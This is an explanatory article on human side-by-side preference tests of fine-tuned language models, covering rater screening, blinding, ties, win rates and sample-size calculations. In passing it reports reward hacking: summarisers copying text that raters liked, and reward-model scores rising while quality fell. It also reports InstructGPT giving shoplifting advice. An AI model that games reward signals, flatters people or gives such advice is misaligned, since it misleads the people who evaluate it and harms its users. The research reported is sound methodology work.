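# Human side-by-side preference tests of fine-tuned language models, their cost and their reproducibility

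## What is a side-by-side preference test?

A side-by-side preference test compares two language models, which are programs that write text in reply to a request. A person, called the rater, reads a request, called the prompt, and an answer from each model, then picks the better answer without knowing which model wrote it. The researchers repeat this over many prompts, usually with several raters, and count how often each model wins. Most often one model is a newer version of the other, and the researchers want to know whether the latest training improved it.

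That training is usually fine-tuning. Developers first train a language model on a vast quantity of text to predict what comes next. The result, called a base model, continues a text rather than answering it. Developers then fine-tune the model, training it further on chosen examples or on feedback, so that it gives answers. Lambert (2025) gives an example in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Given the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was", a base model produced George W. Bush's name, followed by text about the governor of Florida, an executive order and the Gregorian calendar. A fine-tuned model replied in two sentences, with Bush's name and the dates of his presidency.

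### Learning from comparisons

Much of the feedback has come from people, through a sequence of steps that became standard with OpenAI's InstructGPT, the subject of *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). First, people write examples of good answers, called demonstrations, and the model learns to imitate them. Raters then compare answers that the model has produced. The developers use these comparisons to train a second model, the reward model, which gives higher scores to answers that people would probably choose. Finally, the developers use reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward, to shift the language model towards answers that earn high scores. Developers now add other stages, such as reinforcement learning on mathematical problems whose solutions a program can check, and get part of the feedback from language models.

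The step from comparisons to scores rests on a small piece of mathematics. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, used it to train simulated robots and players of Atari games. Their raters watched two clips of a second or two and could prefer one, call them equally good, or decline to compare them. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two items, the model puts the chance that a rater prefers A at

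exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))).

Equal scores give a chance of 50%, and a lead of one point gives 73%. Fitting the reward model means adjusting the scores until these predicted chances match the recorded choices as closely as possible. Christiano and colleagues counted "equally good" as half a choice for each clip and discarded the pairs that raters could not compare. The formula uses only the difference between two scores, so adding ten points to every score leaves every prediction the same, and comparisons alone cannot determine where zero lies.

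A rater compares answers in the same way whether the developers use the verdict for training or for testing. In training, both answers typically come from the model under development or its close relatives, and the developers use the verdict to train the reward model. In a test, one answer comes from the new model and the other from the baseline, the model it is measured against, and the researchers add the verdict to a tally. Some chat services show their users two answers and ask them to choose. Lambert notes that the choice may feed the next round of training or only an evaluation, depending on the service. Comparison suits both purposes because people can tell a good answer from a bad one far more easily than they can write a good one. A drawback of using it for both is that the test measures what the model was trained to do, which is win comparisons. This is one reason to bring in held-out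 raters, people who produced none of the training data.

### Why a choice and not a score

A test of arithmetic needs no raters because there is an answer key. When Lambert asked two chatbots for a short poem about an optimistic goldfish, both poems were competent, and no key could settle which was better. Having a program score answers by how closely they resemble a reference answer also fails for open-ended requests. *HELM Instruct*, a 2024 framework by Zhang, Mai and colleagues for evaluating how well models follow instructions, gives the example of someone asking for a weekend activity. If the reference answer is about sport, a suggestion to have dinner with friends gets a very low mark because it shares hardly a word with the reference, though there is nothing wrong with the suggestion.

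People have to judge the answers. Asking them to choose between two answers avoids a problem with scoring each one separately, say from 1 to 5: raters use such scales differently, so one person's 3 may be another's 4. Christiano and colleagues chose comparisons mainly because they found that people gave consistent comparisons much more easily than consistent scores.

In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026) found that experts agreed more when they chose between pairs than when they gave scores. Fifteen experts judged 150 Chinese paintings both ways, with five experts for each of three kinds of painting. The researchers measured agreement with Kendall's W, which runs from 0 to 1 and rises as people's rankings become more similar. It was 0.795 for choices and 0.697 for scores. Each expert made 612 choices for every 50 scores, which could have caused the gap, but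 the researchers report that it remained when they equalised the number of judgments.

Paintings are quite different from chatbot answers, and the gain looks smaller in work on language. In *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment*, Song, Riley and colleagues (2025) asked professional translators to judge the same machine translations in three ways: marking errors in one translation at a time, marking errors in two translations side by side, and simply choosing the better of two. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect agreement.

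| How the translators judged | Chinese to English | English to German |
|---|---|---|
| Marking errors, one translation at a time | 0.218 | 0.235 |
| Choosing the better of two | 0.238 | 0.240 |
| Marking errors, two side by side | 0.251 | 0.359 |

Simply choosing between two translations barely improved agreement, but it took about 60% less time than marking errors in single translations. It also produced more than twice as many ties. Song and colleagues' history of the field suggests that neither comparing translations nor judging them singly is established as the better method. Organisers of WMT, a long-running series of machine-translation evaluations, used a five-point scale in 2006, changed to rankings in 2007 to improve agreement, and had returned to scores by 2016, this time from 0 to 100. In 2021 they introduced detailed error marking because, as machine translation improved, the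 scores had begun to place good human translations below machine output.

There is also contrary evidence on effort. In *Which Method(s) to Pick when Evaluating Large Language Models with Humans?*, Popp, Keck and colleagues gave the same eight texts to four groups of five participants, each using a different method. Comparing the texts in pairs took 61 minutes on average, and scoring them directly took 26. But the pairwise group had to judge all 28 possible pairs. A test of one new model against one baseline has only one pair per prompt, so most of the extra time disappears. All four methods put the same one of four models first but ordered the other three differently, and that result is harder to dismiss.

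The format may even change which qualities raters look at. *Peering Through Preferences* (2023) had raters score answers from 1 to 7, either seeing two answers together or seeing each alone. In 58% of 500 comparisons, the two sets of scores were inconsistent about which answer was better. The paper's explanation is that people attend to different qualities when they can see a rival answer. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025) used language models as judges and found that assertive, long-winded or flattering text influenced their choices between two answers more than the scores they gave answers separately. That experiment doesn't show whether people are influenced in the same way.

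On balance, there is a modest case that choices are the more consistent format. It probably matters more in practice that developers who have just fine-tuned a model want to know whether it is better than the one they had, which is already a comparison of two models.

### What the choice leaves out

A preference between two answers doesn't show how good either one is. When Zhang and colleagues wrote their paper, GPT-4 had a rating of 1162 on Chatbot Arena, a public site that computes its ratings from visitors' votes between pairs of answers. The rating placed GPT-4 above weaker models, but it didn't show whether GPT-4 made things up in 1% of its answers or in half of them. Reward model scores have the same limitation because they have no fixed zero. The better of two answers may still be bad, and Lambert points out that raters sometimes choose between two wrong answers.

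Scores keep some of this information, and they can work better than comparisons for ranking many models. Levtsov and Ustalov (2025), in *Confidence and Stability of Global and Pairwise Scores in NLP Evaluation*, found in computational experiments that scores gave more reliable overall rankings. Comparisons were good at finding strong models with low scores, especially in tasks such as text generation, where quality is hard to define.

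A rater's choice also doesn't show the reason for it. Zhang and colleagues compare two answers about smelly gym shoes, one two sentences long and the other a list of seven tips. One rater may pick the list for its detail, and another the short answer for its brevity. Zhang and colleagues therefore had their raters score every answer on five criteria, including completeness and conciseness, which favor different answers here. A single overall verdict can also hide serious faults. In the experiments in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023), factual errors had little effect on raters' overall scores.

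### Reading the result

Suppose that a laboratory tests a new model against its predecessor on 200 prompts, with one judgment for each. Raters prefer the new model 110 times and the baseline 70 times, and 20 times they call a tie, a verdict that neither answer is better. The win rate is the share of comparisons in which raters prefer the new model, with a tie counting as half a win:

(110 + 10) / 200 = 60%.

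Another option is to exclude the ties, which leaves 180 decisive judgments, those in which the rater picked a side. The new model won 110 of these, or 61.1%. The preference margin is the probability that a rater who picks a side picks the new model, minus one half. The estimate from this test is 0.611 − 0.5 = 0.111. A different sample of prompts and raters would give a somewhat different estimate.

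The two percentages are close only because there were few ties. With 55 wins, 35 losses and 110 ties, the new model would still take 61.1% of the decisive judgments and the margin would still be 0.111, but the win rate would drop to 55%. The win rate exceeds one half by the margin multiplied by the share of decisive judgments, which is 0.111 × 0.9 = 0.10 in the original example. A published win rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how many ties there were and how the researchers counted them. Counting only outright wins, for example, would give a win rate of 55% for the original test too.

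The number of ties depends partly on the rating scale. On a five-point scale, running from "A is much better" through "tie" to "B is much better", raters can decline to choose. A scale with an even number of points, such as the eight-point one Anthropic used in early work, forces a choice. Developers generally reduce these grades to a simple preference when they train a reward model, and a win rate also counts narrow and large wins equally. Levtsov and Ustalov found that frequent ties increase the number of comparisons needed before a ranking settles, which makes a test longer.

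Raters sometimes disagree about the same pair. Inter-rater agreement is how often two raters give the same verdict, and researchers report it either raw or corrected for chance. If two raters each pick either side equally often, they would agree half the time by chance, so 80% raw agreement is only 30 percentage points above chance. Cohen's kappa, a common correction, divides that margin by the largest margin possible, which gives (0.8 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.6.

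Ties affect this figure too. *Who Pays More for Safety?* (2026) compares a language model's verdicts with those of three native speakers, one each for English, Korean and Chinese, on roughly 100 pairs per language. Kappa was between 0.63 and 0.66. When neither the model nor the speaker called a tie, they picked the same winner in 88 to 93% of pairs. They picked opposite winners in the other 7 to 12%, so the paper slightly overstates its result when it concludes that disagreement is confined to the boundary between a tie and a win.

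A figure such as 60% can blur three questions: whether the new model is preferred, by whom, and whether it is better aligned. On the first it is direct evidence, for the prompts in the test. The second depends on who did the judging. The InstructGPT team acknowledged that its training aligned the model to the preferences of "a specific group of people", mostly its own raters and researchers. Several other methods put someone, or something, else in the rater's place. An LLM judge is a language model that researchers prompt to choose between the two answers. A public voting site, such as Chatbot Arena (now called Arena), lets any visitor put a prompt to two anonymous models and vote. In an A/B test a company gives different versions of a model to different users of a live product and compares how the users behave. (Popp and colleagues use "AB testing" for ordinary side-by-side comparison, so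 the label alone does not tell a reader which method a study used.)

A model is better aligned if it acts more as people intend and value. Winning more comparisons does not show that the new model is better aligned, because people can prefer a false answer for its tone or flattery.

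## How is the test run, and who should the raters be?

Researchers at OpenAI worked out much of today's procedure after an early attempt went wrong. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), they used raters' choices to train models to summarise text. The models became "smart copiers", which mostly reproduced passages of the original, because the raters preferred copied summaries. The researchers hadn't wanted this, and they often disagreed with the raters about which summary was better.

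Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, tried again with Reddit posts and put far more work into choosing and training raters. The researchers first compared many summaries themselves, then hired a few raters and discussed the disagreements before writing instructions for a larger group. New raters went through paid training, in which they sometimes learned immediately which summary the researchers had chosen and why. The researchers kept only those who met minimum standards for speed and agreement with them. On one set of comparisons, raters then agreed with researchers 77 ± 2% of the time, and researchers agreed with each other 73 ± 4% of the time.

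OpenAI's *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* extended this approach to general requests. InstructGPT is a fine-tuned version of the base model GPT-3, and its evaluation illustrates most of the steps in a careful test.

| Step | Error it prevents |
|---|---|
| Choose prompts that are new to both models | Rewarding memory, or picking tasks that suit one model |
| Freeze both models and their settings | Comparing moving targets, or crediting a model with a better setting |
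| Generate and save every answer before rating starts | Replacing weak answers with better ones |
| Hide which model wrote which answer | Raters favouring the model they expect to be better |
| Randomise left and right, and the order of the pairs | Habitual choice of one side; tiredness affecting one model more |
| Instruct and screen the raters | Careless verdicts, and raters applying different standards |
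| Give some pairs to several raters | Mistaking one person's taste for a general preference |
| Analyse the verdicts by a rule fixed in advance | Choosing the count that flatters the new model |

### Prompts, baselines and settings

The InstructGPT prompts came mainly from customers who had tried earlier versions of the model on the Playground web page. The team split the prompts into training and test sets by customer, so that no customer appeared in both. One customer may send the same request many times with a different article pasted in, and a random split would have put near-copies in both sets. The team also removed prompts that shared a long opening and limited each customer to about 200. The test set had 3,196 prompts, fewer than two per customer on average.

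These customers were writing for a model that follows instructions, which probably put GPT-3 at a disadvantage. The team therefore ran a second test on prompts that customers had sent to GPT-3. These prompts often start a text for the model to continue. One illustrative example lists the boys' names "Alfred" and "Theo" and leaves the third line blank for the model to fill in. The results didn't change significantly, although the larger InstructGPT models did slightly worse on this set.

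GPT-3 also does better with a few-shot prompt, which puts worked examples before the request to show the model what the user wants. Two members of the team competed to write the best one. Each spent an hour with GPT-3, and they chose the prompt that led to the highest reward model scores for GPT-3's answers. Comparing the fine-tuned model only with GPT-3 without this prompt would have overstated the benefit of fine-tuning, because a user could get part of that gain by writing a better prompt.

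To compare several models, the team tested each against a common baseline, a 175-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 that it had fine-tuned only on demonstrations. The baseline's performance was near the middle of the group. Against a very weak or very strong baseline, most win rates would be near 100% or zero, making the models hard to tell apart.

A common baseline saves comparisons, but it is a rough substitute for a direct contest. The figures in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* allow a check. InstructGPT had a win rate of 73.4% against the baseline. A version of GPT-3 fine-tuned on FLAN, a collection of public language tasks, had 29.8%. Under the formula in the previous section, the odds of winning a direct contest are the ratio of the two models' odds against the baseline:

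(0.734 / 0.266) / (0.298 / 0.702) = 6.5.

Odds of 6.5 to 1 mean that InstructGPT should win 87% of direct comparisons with the FLAN model, but raters preferred it 78 ± 4% of the time. For the model trained on T0, another collection of public tasks, the same calculation predicts 88%, and the direct result was 79 ± 4%. Ties may explain some of the gap, because the formula doesn't account for them. A laboratory that wants to know how often its new model beats the old one should compare the two directly.

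The next step is to fix the models' settings, including temperature, which controls how much chance affects each word they generate. At zero, a model always produces the most probable word. Stiennon and colleagues used zero for every model in their final evaluations because low temperatures had produced better summaries in an earlier trial. Using the same temperature for every model may still favour one of them. For the sample answers printed with the InstructGPT results, the team used a temperature of 1 for InstructGPT and 0.7 for GPT-3, which writes poorly at high temperatures, and noted that this slightly disadvantaged InstructGPT. Researchers need to report the temperatures they use and keep them fixed, because a change in temperature can be mistaken for a change in the model. They also need to save the answers, because a company can update a model without changing its name, and nobody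 can then generate the same answers again.

### Hiding and shuffling the answers

At a minimum, raters should not see the models' names. *Training language models in simulation for psychiatric intake* (2026) also removed formatting markers, turn counts and information about length from the transcripts that psychiatrists were to judge. It excluded psychiatrists who had worked on the system or had published on AI in psychiatry within the past 24 months, because they might expect a particular result. When a clue is part of the product, removing it also removes a real difference between the models. For example, if one model lays out its answers more clearly, standardising the layout protects the blinding but hides that advantage from the raters.

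The blinding in *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) looks weaker. Each participant put 62 questions to ten models, and later rated the 620 answers with the models' names removed. Participants may well recognise some of the answers they collected, so having someone else generate them is safer.

Position matters because raters who can't decide may habitually pick the same side. Suppose a rater judges 100 pairs, can't choose between the answers in 20 of them, and always picks the left-hand answer in those 20. In the other 80, the rater picks the new model 48 times. The new model wins 68 comparisons if it is always on the left, but only 48 if it is always on the right, which makes it appear worse than its predecessor. With random positions it wins about 58, the same score as if the rater had called the 20 difficult pairs ties and each tie counted as half a win.

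Randomising doesn't make a rater who habitually picks the same side any more informative, so researchers also look for such raters. *SIPO* (2025), a study of image generators, discarded responses from raters who chose the same side almost every time, and gave their pairs to others if the researchers noticed early enough. It also shuffled the order of the 200 comparisons for each group of raters, so that tiredness would not always affect the same pairs. Tiredness is a serious concern in longer studies such as *Response drift across frontier large language models*, whose participants each spent about 60 hours rating.

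The form's design can also lead raters into a habit. In *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (2026), doctors could mark two answers "about equal", but the form didn't preselect that option. If it had, a rater in a hurry could have produced a long run of ties by pressing "next".

### Instructing and screening the raters

OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through Upwork, a freelancing site, and Scale AI, a company that supplies labelled data. Candidates took a screening test with four parts:

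- They marked text as sensitive or not, and the researchers measured how often the candidates agreed with them.
- They ranked answers to customers' prompts, again for comparison with the researchers' rankings.
- They wrote answers to sensitive prompts, which the researchers graded from 1 to 7.
- They listed the topics and cultural groups for which they felt able to recognise sensitive speech.

The team looked for about 75% agreement on the first two parts and an average grade of 6 on the third. The thresholds were loose, and the final selection was subjective.

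Many studies screen for more basic things, such as whether raters are paying attention and can tell good output from bad. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) recruited 12 people online, gave each of them two attention checks among ten real items, and removed the data of anyone who failed. *Preferences of a Voice-First Nation* (2026), a comparison of synthetic speech in Indian languages, required candidates to pick a clean recording over a clearly degraded one and then, in a second round, to justify their choices. *The Ongiini-Eval-OW Benchmark* (2026), a plan for testing translation into two Namibian languages, calls for five to ten translations of known quality in each session to filter out raters who misjudge them.

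Attention checks remove people who aren't reading or can't perceive the difference. Selecting people for agreement with the researchers also favors raters who share the researchers' taste. Stiennon and colleagues did this deliberately in their work on summaries. They defined a good summary by their own judgment and hired raters because they couldn't make all the comparisons themselves. High agreement between raters and researchers then shows that the raters are good substitutes for the researchers, but it is weak evidence of what Reddit readers want.

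Instructions have a similar influence. The InstructGPT raters received definitions of helpful, truthful and harmless answers, with rules for cases in which these qualities conflict. The rules put helpfulness to the user first when raters were producing the training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first for most tasks in the final evaluation. Raters could still prefer a much more helpful answer that was only slightly less truthful or harmless, unless the subject was high-stakes, such as medical or legal advice.

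One of the published samples shows how much this could matter. Asked how to steal from a grocery shop without getting caught, GPT-3 produced a useless list of other questions. InstructGPT gave advice on stealing, which the team attributed to the priority on helpfulness in training. A rater following the training rule would probably choose InstructGPT's answer, while one following the evaluation rule could reasonably choose GPT-3's. The team had a good reason to change the rule, since truthfulness and harmlessness were what it really cared about, but the final test did not measure exactly what the model had been trained to do. A win under the new rule is in one respect more impressive, because the model had to meet a standard that its training had put second. A loss is harder to interpret, because either poor learning or the change of standard could have caused it.

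### Collecting and analysing the verdicts

The InstructGPT raters first gave each answer a score from 1 to 7 and ticked boxes for particular faults. Then they ranked all the answers to the prompt from best to worst, and were encouraged to mark similar ones as ties. The team took its pairwise preferences from these rankings. Ranking is efficient because four answers give six pairs and nine give 36. But the pairs are not independent, since an answer that is unusually good, or that one rater overrates, wins every pair it belongs to. When the team treated such pairs as separate examples in training, the reward model fitted them too closely and predicted new choices less well. In a test, treating them as separate observations would make the result look more precise than it is.

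Repeated judgments of the same pair also show how far a verdict depends on the rater. Most of the InstructGPT comparisons were labelled by only one contractor each, because of cost. Stiennon and colleagues also collected one verdict for most pairs, but took 10 to 20% of each rater's questions from a shared pool. Where three raters had judged the same pair, their most common verdict matched the researchers' choice 77% of the time, compared with 72% for a single rater. The next section, on sample size, discusses whether it would be better to use those extra judgments on new prompts.

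Agreement between raters can be measured only if they score some of the same items. *The Effects of Incremental Instruction Delivery on Language-Model Creative Writing* (2026) had three people score the same 50 pairs of texts, so their consistency could be measured. A separate preference test used 30 pairs with one rater for each, so agreement is unknown. It is also unknown for the psychiatrists' scores.

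Raters' standards can also change over time. Stiennon and colleagues checked for this by including comparisons between summaries from an unchanged model and summaries written by people in most batches of work. A change in the model's win rate would probably have meant that the raters' standards had changed, but the rate stayed roughly constant.

The analysis may have to separate the quality researchers want to measure from a feature that accompanies it, such as length. Stiennon and colleagues' models had learned to write longer summaries, which can cover more. After the researchers adjusted for length, raters' preference for the models' summaries over those written by people fell by about five percentage points, but was still about 65% for the larger model. The adjusted figure is more relevant if users want short answers.

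InstructGPT's main result was large enough that most of these concerns do not overturn it. In direct comparisons between models of 175 billion parameters, raters preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 85 ± 3% of the time, and to GPT-3 with the few-shot prompt 71 ± 4% of the time. The conference version of *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* gives these margins as 95% confidence intervals, which are calculated by a method that captures the true value in 95% of repeated samples. Two hours of work on the prompt reduced InstructGPT's preference rate by 14 percentage points, which is a strong argument for prompting the baseline well.

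### Training raters or held-out raters?

The contractors who carried out the main evaluation belonged to the same team that had supplied the training data. Their ratings are a sensible way to check whether the model learned their preferences, but they are poor evidence of whether anyone else will like the result.

When asked a simple question, InstructGPT sometimes replied that there was no single answer and listed several possibilities, even when one answer was fairly clear. OpenAI's team suspected that this came partly from its instruction to raters to reward humility about what one knows. Raters who have followed that instruction for months may approve of such an answer even if it would irritate a user with a simple question.

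*Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?* (2019) had already looked for this kind of dependence in collections of language-understanding questions. It set aside all the questions written by one prolific contributor, trained a model on the rest, and tested it on that person's questions. A model that had learned the contributors' habits instead of the task should do worse on questions from a new contributor.

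For InstructGPT, OpenAI also hired raters who had produced none of the training data, and they preferred the model to GPT-3 about as often as the training raters did. This is the study's most direct evidence that the gain carries over to other people, because these raters judged the finished model's answers.

The team also reported that training raters agreed with each other 72.6 ± 1.5% of the time and held-out raters 77.3 ± 1.3% of the time, which is slightly surprising because the held-out raters had not taken the screening test. These figures measure agreement within each group, so the two groups could still prefer different answers. Agreement also depends on how hard the pairs are. In the work on summaries, the researchers agreed with each other about 65% of the time on the hardest pairs, where one model had written both summaries, and about 80% on the easiest. The higher agreement among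 held-out raters therefore doesn't show that they were more careful, unless both groups judged pairs of similar difficulty.

A second check did test whether results carry over from one group of raters to another. The team split its training raters into five groups, trained a reward model on the choices of four, and tested how well it predicted the choices of the fifth, repeating this until each group had been left out once. The reward models predicted the choices of raters in their own training groups with 72.4 ± 0.4% accuracy and those of the left-out groups with 69.6 ± 0.9%. (An appendix swaps these two figures, apparently by mistake.) Guessing would give 50%, so the models' advantage over chance was about seven-eighths as large for new raters as for the raters they were trained on.

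That is encouraging, but all five groups had passed the same screening test, which favoured candidates who agreed with the researchers, so the held-out raters weren't very different from the rest. The check also covers only the reward model's predictions, and good predictions do not guarantee a good final model. Stiennon and colleagues found that when they trained a summariser too hard against a reward model, the reward model's scores kept rising while people liked the summaries less. A developer still has to show the finished model's answers to held-out raters.

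The held-out raters were a limited check because they came from the same two vendors as the training raters. The two groups were likely to have similar backgrounds and similar experience of this kind of paid work. They also used the same interface and, presumably, the same instructions. If the instructions led raters to prefer hedged answers, for example, both groups would show that preference. OpenAI's team called the experiment preliminary and said it needed more work on broader groups of users and on requests about which people disagree.

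Neither group had written the prompts. Raters had to work out what a customer wanted from the text alone, and they skipped requests that were too unclear. A contractor rating a short advertisement can only guess whether it would sell the product, which the customer who asked for it would know.

The choice of raters depends on what the researchers intend to claim. The training raters are enough to check that training has worked, and they already know the task. A claim that users will prefer the new model needs held-out raters who resemble the users and, preferably, were recruited from a different source. Raters need expertise when recognising a good answer requires it, as in medicine. These requirements can conflict. *The Ongiini-Eval-OW Benchmark* chose many native speakers from among its expected users over one or two academic linguists, and planned to add a linguist or two as a check where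 possible. Stiennon and colleagues had used their own taste as the standard for summaries, but thought this would often be wrong for tasks on which people disagree about how a model should behave. For those tasks, they recommended hiring raters from the groups that the model affects.

A laboratory that can afford both kinds of rater should have them judge the same pairs of answers. It could then measure agreement between the groups directly and see which answers please only the people who trained the model.

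## How many judgments are needed, and what do they cost?

The number of judgments needed depends mostly on how close the two models are. Raters preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 85% of the time, and about 20 judgments would probably have been enough to show that they preferred it. The preference between two successive versions of a chatbot may be only 55% or 52%. Detecting a 55% preference takes hundreds of judgments, and detecting a 52% preference takes thousands.

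### Deriving the sample size

Suppose that raters who pick a side choose the new model with probability ½ + δ, where δ is the preference margin. Researchers collect n independent decisive judgments and calculate the new model's share. If they repeated the test, the share would vary with a standard deviation, called the standard error, of about 1 / (2√n) when the models are close. With 100 judgments, the standard error is five percentage points.

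The researchers then choose a significance level, which is how often they are willing to announce a difference between models that are equally good. At the usual 5%, they announce one when the share lies more than 1.96 standard errors from one half. The test is two-sided, meaning that it allows for the new model being worse as well as better. They also choose the statistical power. For the share to pass the threshold in 90% of samples, the true share has to lie another 1.28 standard errors beyond it. The smallest margin that the test can reliably detect is therefore

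δ = (1.96 + 1.28) × 1 / (2√n),

and solving for n gives

n = (1.96 + 1.28)² / (4δ²) ≈ 2.63 / δ².

*How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (Lee, 2026) recommends this formula for planning preference tests. Changing the significance level or power changes only the two numbers in the bracket. For instance, accepting 80% power reduces the number of judgments needed by a quarter.

| Preference margin | New model's share of decisive judgments | Decisive judgments required |
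|---|---|---|
| 0.35 | 85% | 21 |
| 0.10 | 60% | 263 |
| 0.05 | 55% | 1,051 |
| 0.02 | 52% | 6,570 |

Halving the margin quadruples the number of judgments needed. The formula slightly overestimates this number when the margin is large, because verdicts vary less when one model usually wins. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of whether language models favour their own answers, calculated that it needed about 114 observations to distinguish a win rate of 65% from 50% at 90% power, while the formula gives 117.

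In the example from the first section, a new model won 110 of 180 decisive judgments. A test of that size has a 90% chance of detecting a margin of 0.12. The estimated margin was 0.111, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.04 to 0.18. This is good evidence that raters prefer the new model, but the interval is too wide to show precisely by how much.

A test that is too small can miss a real improvement or exaggerate it. With 200 decisive judgments and a true margin of 0.05, the power is only 29%, so about seven tests in ten would miss the improvement. The other three would exaggerate it, because the new model's share must reach 57% to be significant and its true share is 55%. A laboratory that runs many small tests and publishes only the significant ones will overstate its progress even if it reports every number correctly.

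An inconclusive result from a small test doesn't show that the models are equally good. Lee's main advice for inconclusive tests is to publish the win rate together with the smallest margin that the test could have detected. For 200 judgments, that margin is about 0.115.

Lee also recommends a pilot of 30 to 100 decisive judgments to estimate the margin before planning the full test. In one worked example, the new model wins 56% of 50 pilot judgments, and the formula gives a full test size of 731. But with only 50 judgments, the win rate is uncertain by about 14 percentage points either way. The true margin could be 0.20, which needs fewer than 70 judgments, or the new model could be worse than the old one. A pilot can identify an easy comparison but can't reliably estimate how many judgments a hard one needs. It is safer to decide which margin would justify releasing the new model and plan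 the test to detect that margin.

### Ties, repeated raters and repeated prompts

The formula counts only decisive judgments, but researchers pay for ties too. If 30% of verdicts are ties, they have to collect 1,051 / 0.7, or about 1,500, judgments to get 1,051 decisive ones. Counting each tie as half a win doesn't reduce that number. The win rate is then only 0.05 × 0.7 = 0.035 above one half, which makes the difference harder to detect. The scores also vary less, because 30% of them are now exactly one half, but this only partly offsets the smaller difference, and the test still takes about 1,500 judgments.

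Ties are also more common when two models are closely matched. Lee found a median tie rate of 11.4% among pairs of models on Chatbot Arena, and 21.1% among pairs with a margin of 0.10 or less.

A larger problem is that the formula assumes independent judgments, while a laboratory usually gets many from each rater. One rater may like long answers and another short ones, so a rater who has chosen the new model once is slightly more likely to choose it again. Statisticians describe this with the within-rater correlation, written ρ, which is zero if verdicts from the same rater are no more alike than verdicts from different raters. If each rater gives m judgments, the information in n judgments is equivalent to that in

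n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones. Take 1,000 judgments from 10 raters and a correlation of 0.02. The divisor is 1 + 99 × 0.02 = 2.98, so the 1,000 judgments carry the information of about 336. A correlation of 0.02 sounds negligible, but it means that raters' individual rates of choosing the new model typically differ from the average by seven percentage points, which is plausible for questions of taste.

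| Raters | Judgments from each | Equivalent independent judgments |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 336 |
| 25 | 40 | 562 |
| 50 | 20 | 725 |
| 100 | 10 | 847 |

Asking the same people for more judgments soon stops helping. With 10 raters and this correlation of 0.02, the total can never exceed the equivalent of 10 / 0.02 = 500 independent judgments, however many each rater makes. Those 10 people therefore cannot reliably establish a margin of 0.05 for raters in general, though they can establish it for their own preferences, which may be enough for a developer who only wants to know whether training has worked.

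Lee found that correlation between votes on the same prompt hardly mattered on Arena. But over 99.9% of prompts appeared only once for a given pair of models, so there were almost no such votes to compare. The result therefore can't be used to estimate how much raters' habits matter in a laboratory's small panel.

The same formula can be used to decide between collecting several verdicts on each pair of answers and collecting one verdict on each of more prompts. InstructGPT's training raters agreed with each other about 73% of the time. If chance agreement is 50%, that implies a correlation of about 0.46 between two verdicts on the same pair. Three verdicts on each of 350 prompts would then be worth about 550 independent judgments, whereas one verdict on each of 1,050 prompts would be worth 1,050 if every verdict came from a different rater. New prompts are therefore the better use of money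 when prompts are cheap, though it is still worthwhile to have several raters judge a small shared set to measure agreement.

Simple formulas become unreliable when a test involves many models and each rater gives several judgments. Simulation is a good alternative. *A Dual Evaluation for Music Transcription* (2026) planned a ranking of 24 systems by simulating the whole experiment with different numbers of participants. It aimed for a 90% chance of recovering the ranking, and the smallest simulated panel that met this target had 80 people. The study recruited 106 people, who gave 30 judgments each.

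### Comparing with the predecessor directly

A laboratory can avoid some of this expense by comparing the new model directly with the old one, instead of testing the new model against a third model and subtracting the win rate the old model already has against it.

Suppose the laboratory can afford 1,051 judgments. In a direct test, the new model's share has a standard error of 1.54 percentage points. If the laboratory instead splits the judgments equally between two tests against the third model, each win rate has a standard error of 2.18 points. Both errors affect the difference between the win rates, which has a standard error of √2 × 2.18 = 3.08 points, twice that of the direct test. Since quadrupling a sample halves its standard error, the indirect comparison needs four times as many judgments, about 4,200, to detect a difference of the same size. If the laboratory already has a precise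 win rate for the old model, it pays only for the new model's half, about 2,100 judgments.

*Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) gives a sample-size calculation for a planned comparison of chatbot answers obtained in different ways. Distinguishing rates of 50% and 57% at 80% power required 796 observations in each group, or 1,592 in total. A direct test of a 57% preference at the same power needs about 400, so the ratio is again about four to one.

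*AlpacaFarm* (Dubois, Li and colleagues, 2023), a study of cheaper ways to develop chatbots, provides an example. Raters compared each of its models with Davinci003, an OpenAI model, on 805 prompts. They preferred a model trained by reinforcement learning in 55.1 ± 1.7% of comparisons, and a method that generates 1,024 answers and keeps the one with the highest reward score in 50.7 ± 1.8%. These margins are about one standard error, so if the two results are independent, the 4.4-point gap between them has a standard error of 2.5 points and could easily be chance. If raters had compared the two methods directly on 805 prompts and preferred the reinforcement-learning model 54.4% of the time, the result would have been 2.5 standard errors above 50%, with half as many judgments.

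The factor of four assumes that the two sets of results are independent. When both models are compared with the same answers from the third model, a poor answer loses to both and a good one may beat both, so part of the error cancels. If the correlation between the two sets of results is 0.5, the indirect route needs only twice as many judgments as a direct comparison. It needs fewer judgments than a direct comparison only if the correlation exceeds 0.75.

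The factor also assumes that the difference between two models is equally large whether they are compared directly or each is compared with a third model. This is roughly true when the third model is about as good as the other two, but the difference shrinks when the third model is weak. If the old model beats the third model 80% of the time, a new model that would win 55% of direct contests with the old one should beat the third model about 83% of the time, by the formula used for reward models. Detecting that three-point gap takes about 6,900 independent judgments. A common opponent still reduces the number of tests when there are many models to rank, since ten models need ten tests against a common opponent and 45 against each other.

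### How close are real models?

Lee examined 34 pairs of models that had at least 200 decisive votes each on Chatbot Arena. Six pairs, or 17.6%, had margins of 0.10 or less. The median margin in those six was 0.072, which requires 506 judgments. But half of the 34 pairs had margins of at least 0.32, for which about 26 judgments are enough.

With only 34 pairs, the true proportion of close contests could be from about 8% to 34%. The figure probably understates the difficulty for a developer, because a model and its immediate predecessor are likely to be closer than two models that happened to be paired on a public site.

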